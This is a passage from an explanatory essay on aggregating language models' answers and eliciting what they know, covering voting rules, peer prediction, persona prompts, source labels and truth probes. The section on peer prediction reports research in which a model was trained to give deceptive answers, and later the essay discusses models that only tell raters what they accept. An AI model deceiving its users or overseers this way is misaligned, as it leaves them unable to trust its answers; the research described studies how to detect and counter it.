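Both descriptions could be partly right. If the opposite of the method's answer was right on 80% of the questions, the method was right on 20%, or seven of the 35. The paper also reports 5.7% accuracy on this benchmark, or two of the 35, but doesn't say which method produced it. If that was the majority vote's accuracy, the surprisingly popular method beat the majority but still did much worse than a coin toss. However, the largest gain for any individual model was only about five points, for Qwen3-235B.

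How the exam's creators chose the questions may explain the reversal. They tried candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Among questions with only two possible answers, this left those on which the models tended to give the same wrong answer. Later models share many of those mistakes, so almost any method based on their answers will do worse than guessing. If the majority was right on 5.7% of the questions, reversing its answers would have scored 94%, better than reversing the surprisingly popular answers. These 35 questions therefore show little about how the method would work on an ordinary set.

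The wording of the prediction prompt also limits the results. Asking a model to predict other models' answers follows the original method but doesn't use what the model has learned about people. A model that has learned that phone batteries don't need draining, and that most people think they do, might reasonably predict that other models will also answer correctly. Its answer and its prediction would then agree, and the results wouldn't reflect what it had learned about the popular mistake.

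### Predicting agreement without knowing the truth

Models' predictions of the vote closely followed the actual vote, but their stated confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that models are better at predicting agreement than at recognising the truth. We would expect this if models share most of their answers, because a model could then predict the vote quite well by predicting that others will give the same answer it does, whether or not that answer is true.

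To test whether models can agree without any relevant knowledge, the researchers gave them 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was right, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would explain. The highest score was 0.35, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The measure accounts for each model's overall preference for certain letters, so these models must have responded to the strings in similar ways. They might, for example, have chosen a letter that appeared in the string.

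Shared facts therefore can't be the only source of agreement. But the test doesn't show how much such habits affect answers to real questions, where a model has a better basis for its answer. The researchers suggest a modest use for agreement. If a model predicts that others will agree on a difficult question, a developer could treat this as a reason to look up evidence or ask a person.

### Giving better models more votes

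If some models are more accurate than others, an equal vote wastes information. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weight for each model on questions with K options:

weight = ln((K − 1) × accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

The proof assumes that models make independent mistakes once the right answer is fixed. With two options, models that are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time get weights of 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. The other three models can outvote the best one only if they all disagree with it. A model that does only as well as guessing gets a weight of zero.

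This formula requires each model's accuracy. Ai and colleagues estimate accuracy without an answer key, from how often the models agree across many questions. If errors are independent, two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of two-option questions, while a 90% model and a 60% model agree on 58%. A program can search for the accuracies that best fit all the observed agreement rates.

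They also tried the surprisingly popular method, but calculated the predictions instead of asking the models for them. From each model's answer, they calculated how likely the other models were to give each option, based on their past agreement. They prove that, on average, this version gives the right answer a smaller lead than a majority vote does.

In the paper's example, two models are always right and two guess between A and B. Suppose A is right and both guessers say B. Each reliable model's vote for A predicts that the other will also choose A, while a guesser's vote doesn't help predict how any other model will vote.

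| | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 2 | 2 |
| Predicted from the models' answers | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| Predicted if every model had answered differently | 1.67 | 2.33 |

A gets fewer votes than predicted, so the surprisingly popular method selects B. The calculation penalises A because the reliable models agree with each other. The inverse rule that Ai and colleagues propose uses the bottom row instead. For each model, it predicts the other models' answers on the assumption that this model gave a different answer. A then gets more votes than predicted and wins. Over all the ways the guessers could answer, the majority is right 87.5% of the time, the surprisingly popular method is right 75% of the time, and the inverse rule is always right.

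Ai and colleagues suggest that the original method does badly here because models have fewer systematic biases than human crowds. The way they calculate the predictions seems to explain it better. People predicting the vote on Philadelphia can take into account that the city is a tempting wrong answer. Ai and colleagues calculate their predictions from average agreement over a whole dataset, after the order of the options has been shuffled, so the predictions can't reflect what is tempting about one question. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the original method would fail if models predicted the vote on each question.

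They then tested the rules on GPT-4o and three smaller models from other developers. For UltraFeedback, the models judged which of two replies was better; for MMLU, they answered exam questions; and for ARMMAN, they predicted which women would drop out of a telephone programme on maternal health.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Estimated best weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
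| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The new rules beat the majority by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The gains were larger for some weaker panels, reaching 14 points in one case. On MMLU, the best model alone still did better. Ai and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because a user without an answer key can't know which model is best, but public test results often give a good idea of which one it is. Adding the four developers' weaker models lowered the weighted vote's accuracy on MMLU from 90.4% to about 88.5%.

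A harder test used only the MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. The majority vote was right on 17.2% of these, the inverse rule on 18.7%, and the weighted vote on 24.8%. The majority vote, which counts the models equally, could at best tie on these questions, so its low score was expected. The weighted vote did better, but only about as well as guessing among four options.

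Estimating accuracy from agreement could even hurt a minority of models with specialist knowledge. Suppose three models repeat the same myths about batteries and a fourth has learned from engineers. If all the questions are about batteries, the three would often agree, so they would look accurate and get more weight. If the questions cover more topics, the fourth could get a high weight by agreeing with the others about everything else, but the other three could still outvote it on batteries.

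### Rewarding answers that help predict others

Peer prediction uses models' answers to score one another rather than to choose a winner. In Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, several models answer a question in their own words. A separate model, which the researchers call the expert although it can be very weak, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer the expert read, the source, earns

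score = ln(probability of the target's answer after reading the source's / probability before)

If reading the source's answer raises the target's probability from 2% to 10%, the source's score is ln 5, or about 1.6. Each model serves as both source and target, and its scores are added up. The formula has the same structure as Goel's likelihood ratio, but with another model's answer in place of the question.

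The idea is that informative answers help predict other answers. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, but someone who falls for the trick can't predict the right solution. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start from the same beliefs, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. With enough varied models and experts, honesty remains nearly optimal even when the starting beliefs differ.

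For the main training experiment, they gathered 37,079 questions in 85 subjects and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones, without using the correct answers. This recovered most of the accuracy lost in the deceptive training. The expert had only 135 million parameters, but its scores worked better than direct judgments from a 7-billion-parameter model.

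Weak experts were also good at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and it resisted deception better as the gap grew.

But deception differs from a shared misconception. The deceptive models were instructed or trained to withhold correct answers they could otherwise give, and most of the answers they were scored against came from honest copies. When Qiu and colleagues applied the same training to ordinary models, it had little effect. Their theorems also don't cover models that coordinate their lies, a case the researchers call an open problem.

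The scoring could reward models that sincerely repeat a myth in much the same way as models that coordinate a lie. Suppose three models say yes to the battery question and one says no. The expert initially puts the probability that another model says yes at 60%, then raises it to 80% after reading a "yes" or lowers it to 30% after reading a "no". Each "yes" scores about −0.1 and the "no" about −2.1, summed over the other three models. Training on these scores would favour the popular mistake. An explanation could narrow the gap if it mentioned that most people believe the myth, because the expert could then better predict the other answers.

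### Why agreement works better in mathematics

Agreement between models can be good evidence that an answer is correct when there are many ways to be wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem. Qwen3-235B and three models from other companies then each solved the problem once, without seeing the 12 solutions or one another's work. A program chose the solution from the 12 whose final answer matched the most common answer among the four models.

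| Test | Most common of Qwen's 12 answers | Choice by four models' agreement | Best possible choice from the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad problems | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

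On AIME 2024, the four models found a right answer every time Qwen had produced one. The test has only 30 problems and the gain was six of them, but agreement also did better on the much larger olympiad set. Some of the gain might come from the other models being better at mathematics than Qwen, so Liu compared mixed panels with repeated answers from a single model of equal accuracy. The mixed panels still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME.

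Unanimity was an even stronger sign that an answer was correct. All four models agreed on 85% of MATH-500 problems, and they were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% and 70.2% of the time, respectively.

Among these models, errors by those from different companies had an average correlation of 0.47, so a panel of four would be equivalent to only about 1.7 independent models. But that correlation measures only how often two models are wrong on the same problem, not whether they give the same wrong answer. Many models fail on the same hard problems, and in mathematics their wrong answers can differ.

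Choosing the most common answer from several models works better when their mistakes differ. Suppose four models each independently have a 40% chance of solving a problem, and a program chooses the most common answer, breaking ties at random. If every mistake gives a different result, the program is right 61% of the time. If all mistakes give the same result, as they must when there are only two possible answers, it is right 35% of the time.

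This helps reconcile Liu's findings with those of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who used only two-answer questions in their main tests. They argue that combining answers works in mathematics because a program can check the results and remove wrong ones. Liu used no such check, so agreement alone must carry some information. Denisov-Blanch's team also found that repeated samples often repeat a mistake. On MATH problems where a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer accounted for 65% to 87% of its wrong answers. Liu's panels used different models, whose errors were less correlated than those in repeated answers from one model (0.47 compared with 0.68).

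Even different models sometimes agree on a wrong answer, and no voting rule can detect this if they all do. Liu estimates how often it will happen as

sᴹ × probability that all M models are wrong

where s is the chance that a model that is wrong makes the common mistake. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of those in MMLU-Pro. The shared GPQA errors came from familiar conventions and rules of thumb, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another. In one respect they resemble the battery myth, because each model applied a common rule where it didn't fit.

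Suppose four language models answer many questions like the one about batteries, each with two possible answers and a popular mistake. If each is right on 38% of the questions and their errors correlate at 0.47, Liu's model predicts that all four will be wrong together on about 38% and right together on about 16%, so their unanimous answers would be wrong 70% of the time. If the same models answered questions with many possible mistakes, and a wrong model made the most common one only a fifth of the time, all four would agree on that mistake on fewer than one question in a thousand.

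## Other ways to reach what experts know

When several models share a misconception, their agreement makes it look more certain. A user who suspects a misconception needs some sign other than agreement that an answer comes from people who know the subject, or a way to check the answer without relying on anyone's opinion.

### Telling a model to answer as an expert

The easiest method is to begin the prompt with a line such as "You are an expert in batteries." In the mixture-of-authors formula, this should raise e, the probability that the author is an expert, and so make the expert's answer more likely. In practice, it usually has little effect on factual accuracy and sometimes reduces it.

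Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, gave expert roles to nine open models on 27 tasks, mostly exam questions and mathematics. Accuracy rose or did not change significantly on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of role. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did best, improving on 37% of tasks and getting worse on none when the role named a fairly specific field. But Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, got worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11% when given a very narrow specialism. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered some scores by almost 30 percentage points.

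*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that a short prompt giving the model an expert role lowered its accuracy on MMLU's exam questions from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. The same prompts improved the style and format of written replies. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on 1,140 open-ended questions, where roles made answers deeper but less clear.

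Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results, in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined a role with an instruction to reason step by step, and report gains of up to 44 points. The scoring method probably explains much of that largest gain, which came when Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, rose from 23% to 67% on five-option algebra questions. Guessing would score about 20%, yet the same model solved 85% of another set of word problems without a role. A program marked the replies by searching them for an answer letter, so the role may mainly have changed how the model laid out its replies. On OpenBookQA's science questions, the role raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 87% to 94% but lowered Phi-4's from 65% to 40%.

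The formula explains why the gains are usually small. Suppose the role multiplies the odds of an expert author by four. In the worked example, the effect depends on how likely an expert author was to begin with:

| Probability of an expert author before the role | Right answer without the role | Right answer with the role |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 58% |
| 80% | 77% | 86% |
| 95% | 87% | 89% |

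A base model continuing a forum thread might be in the top row, but an assistant is probably nearer the bottom because post-training has already taught it to reply like a well-informed writer. There is also less to gain on exam questions, since many don't involve a mistake that is common among laypeople and that experts avoid.

But the formula can't explain the losses, because if experts are right more often than laypeople, raising e can only help. Hu and colleagues suggest that the role makes the model prioritize following instructions over recalling facts, which would fit the finding that longer roles do more damage.

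Asking a model to answer as an expert can bring out a minority view only if the model has learned what experts say about that question. Otherwise, the model may give the popular answer in an expert's tone. Of the 27 tasks in *Principled Personas*, only TruthfulQA is made up of questions about popular misconceptions. A proper test would compare answers with and without the expert role on questions where surveys show that experts and the public disagree.

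### Labelling and weighting sources in training

Developers can also supply signs of expertise during training by putting a label, such as a web address, before each document. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with web addresses or finely graded quality scores needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* similarly found that a full domain name such as en.wikipedia.org helps much more than an ending such as .org.

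*Metadata Conditioning* offers two explanations for the faster learning. The model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or it may only learn to keep sources apart, without learning which are better. Either could help a user who puts a battery maker's web address before the question, because the address would be a clue about the author. Only the first would help a user who asks the question alone. Neither experiment measured answers to questions on which sources disagree, so the faster learning doesn't show that the model gives experts more weight.

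Developers also use quality scores to decide which pages to repeat or drop, but a high score may not reflect expertise. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes the widely used FineWeb-Edu score. Llama 3 rated 450,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a classifier learned to predict those ratings. A model that had learned the battery myth might give a clear explanation of it a 5.

To see how good such a filter would have to be, suppose it keeps 80% of the expert posts in the worked example, along with some lay posts that it misclassifies as expert.

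| Lay posts kept | Right answers among all posts kept |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 44% |

The filter can be somewhat inaccurate as long as it favours expert posts by more than the factor of 2.5 worked out earlier. This calculation assumes that the filter identifies experts by something other than their answer, such as their vocabulary or a record of sound posts on other subjects. A filter that selects posts for agreeing with the rest of the corpus would remove the engineers' posts first.

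### Sources named in the prompt

Many assistants read search results or uploaded documents before they answer, and these documents often name their sources. Schuster and colleagues tested how named sources affect 13 open models. They invented people, buildings and events, wrote pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail, and attributed each table to an invented source. The details were equally plausible and the format was identical, so the source was the only reason to prefer one answer. Eleven of the 13 models preferred information attributed to either a government agency or a newspaper over information attributed to a named individual or a social media user.

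The researchers then gave the government's version once and strengthened the social media side in three ways.

| Social media side | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, with a table each | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

Repeating the table reversed the models' preference even when the copy came from the same user. Naming a second user without repeating the table changed little. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of people behind it. An instruction to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training the smaller Gemma 3 model further and adding a prompt about credibility together removed up to 79% of the repetition effect.

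This suggests a precaution for anyone who pastes a forum thread into an assistant. If fifty posts repeat the battery myth, replacing them with a single note that fifty posters gave the same advice should reduce the harm. The precaution doesn't make the models good judges of expertise, though. They also preferred newspapers with higher circulation and users with more followers, which are measures of popularity, and an academic title had only a weak effect.

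The word "expert" has a much stronger effect when the prompt reports answers without reasons. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that a group had already answered unanimously. The group's answer was right half the time. The table shows how often the models followed nine unanimous wrong answers.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
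|---|---|---|
| About a supplied passage | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Requiring several steps of reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgments | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The models got roughly one passage question in nine wrong without seeing any group's answers, so some of the errors would have happened anyway. Even so, they followed wrong answers about 20 to 25 percentage points more often when the prompt attributed them to experts instead of other models. Answers attributed to friends had about the same effect as those attributed to other models.

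Deferring to nine experts can be reasonable. In Llama 3.3, where the researchers could measure the shift exactly, nine wrong experts moved the log-odds toward their answer by an average of 7.97. One independent expert who is right 90% of the time would justify a shift of ln 9, or 2.2, so the nine had the weight of about 3.6 such experts. That would be cautious if the "expert" label were true. But anyone can write that label, and on the passage questions the models sometimes gave the experts' answer even when the passage in front of them contradicted it.

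A model's stated trust in a source is a poor guide to whether it will rely on that source. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), older models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when shown how well each had performed, most of the models tended to let the algorithm decide, even when it had done worse.

Correctly labeling an expert in the prompt can recover a minority view that most of the corpus contradicts, because the prompt supplies the view and the model doesn't need to have learned it. But somebody has to find the expert and check their credentials first. These experiments also don't cover the case in the battery thread, where one engineer disagrees with dozens of laypeople, each writing in a separate post.

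### Reading truth from a model's activations

The methods so far work on text. Some researchers instead look inside the model for a sign that it represents a statement as true, regardless of what it writes. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small program that learns to classify statements from these numbers. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers train it on statements known to be true or false, then apply it to new ones.

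Ideally, the score stays the same when the model's words change. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin and tested them on claims that were accepted at the time but are now known to be false. On a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, training Llama 3.3 to play the characters raised the score of these claims by only 0.05, although the model played the roles convincingly. If that holds for the battery question, a probe might show that draining is bad advice even when the model recommends it.

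However, the same claims still scored 0.43 after that training, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, well above ordinary falsehoods. The claims may have been harder to judge, or the probe may partly measure how often people have said something. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how likely a statement is to appear, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) says that such probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. Facts and widely accepted beliefs coincide on most questions, so a probe can score well in tests and still be useless for finding an expert minority.

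Training without labels was meant to avoid depending on what people think is true. In contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, the researcher takes a question and adds "yes" to one copy and "no" to another. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's scores for the two copies, training minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Both terms can be computed without knowing which answers are right. The left term is zero when the two scores add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its denial should. The right term is zero when one of the scores is zero, so it penalizes a probe that assigns 0.5 to every statement.

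In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any feature that divides questions into two groups meets this goal as well as truth does. For the battery question, a probe that tracks the truth gives p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1, while one that tracks popular belief gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0. Both terms are zero for either probe. The method therefore finds whichever feature stands out most in the activations.

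They showed this with film reviews. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everybody copies and said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes could distinguish positive reviews from negative ones when the prompt didn't mention Alice, but when it did, they predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

More recent methods have the same weakness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several on solutions to mathematics problems. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy, compared with less than 2 when one solution was in a different tense. When the researchers asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements mainly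 by whether they leaned left or right.

The accuracy of probes also depends heavily on wording. For *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models, using statements altered with typos, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish. In one of the models, probes scored a true statement above a false one at least 96% of the time when the statements were plain and the facts simple. This separation shrank as the wording became less like ordinary text, even for questions that the model answered correctly. Since the researchers trained new probes for each kind of alteration, the problem seems to lie in the model's activations and not just in what the probes learned. Larger models were no more robust to these changes.

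Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, find that common probes sometimes do worse than asking the model directly. They recommend a probe with a third category for statements the model has no basis for judging, because a probe with only two categories has to label a statement about an invented city's location true or false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes work mainly for facts a model can recall and fail when it has to compute the answer.

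Probes are therefore least reliable on claims that appear rarely in the corpus and contradict what most people say, which are the claims a minority would need them for. A fair test would train a probe on undisputed facts and apply it to questions that the public gets wrong. The plain TruthfulQA results in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* aren't such a test, because those probes were trained on TruthfulQA's own labels and could have learned the style of its answers.

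### Evidence that doesn't depend on counting voices

Rewarding a model for honest answers may not avoid these problems. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training based only on feedback about a model's behaviour can guarantee honest answers, even if all the feedback is correct. Suppose one model reports its best estimate of the truth and another reports whatever its human raters would accept as true. Both give the same answer to every question the raters can check, so they earn the same reward. They differ only on questions that nobody can check, which the reward never covers. Training may still happen to produce the honest model, but the feedback does not favour it over the other.

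The way around this is to make more questions checkable. Friedl and colleagues use the example of Neptune, which astronomers first inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position, which settled the question regardless of how many astronomers had believed in it.

Looking something up is the most common check, but it is only as independent as its sources. A manufacturer's manual rests on tests of the batteries, whereas ten web pages may all rest on one forum post. Retrieved pages also often disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 25% of open-ended factual questions retrieve contradictory evidence even when the question is clear. The paper's method splits a model's reply into separate claims and checks each one against every page. On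 100 questions with conflicting evidence, three recent models about half the time made claims that some pages supported and others contradicted. Telling them to give a balanced answer changed that share by less than two percentage points.

Pointing out the conflicts to a model made its answers to TruthfulQA more truthful. So retrieval can at least alert a user to a minority view. It can't show which view is right by itself, because a claim with nine pages for it and one against looks the same whether an engineer or a crank wrote the dissenting page.

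A model can calculate the answers to some questions instead of relying on forum text. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant discussed a game in which a prize lies behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another that has nothing behind it. She wrote that the contestant should switch to the remaining door, and thousands of readers, some with doctorates, told her she was wrong. She was right because switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong, which happens two times in three. If a model that can run programs simulated 10,000 games, switching would win about 6,667 of them. If switching made no difference, it would win about 5,000, and chance would rarely change that number by more than 100.

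An experiment can overturn a majority in much the same way, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose a model starts from the forum's proportions and gives "no" a probability of 38%. Someone then drains one group of phone batteries before every charge, tops up another group, and finds that the drained ones wear out sooner, by a margin 20 times as likely if "no" is right as if "yes" is. The odds of "no" rise from 0.61 to 12.3, a probability of 92%. If only 1% of posters had said no, the same result would raise "no" to just 17%, but a second independent experiment with the same result would raise it to 80%. Fifty more posts about the first experiment would not change the probability.

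Experiments can correct experts too. In 1984 Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium he suspected of causing ulcers and developed an inflamed stomach. One case proved little about ulcers, but later trials showed that antibiotics cured many of them, and doctors changed their minds. Until then, a method based on signs of expertise would have favored the doctors' earlier view.

### Questions without a check

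For some questions, such evidence doesn't exist yet or never will. Nobody can yet check a forecast of a future event or the effects of taking a new drug for thirty years. Records of a historical event may be lost, and no one can rerun an economy to see what another policy would have done. Whether a government should balance its budget depends partly on values, which no measurement can supply. Friedl and colleagues expect that developers will never be able to observe every fact that matters to them.

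Existing methods give little warning that a question is open. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with statements of political values, no method gave clearly higher confidence for the mathematics. A user can still prefer sources that have been right on questions that evidence has settled, such as an engineer whose other advice about batteries has held up. This helps only if those sources are also more likely to be right on the open question, and the user can't learn whether they are by asking more people or more models.
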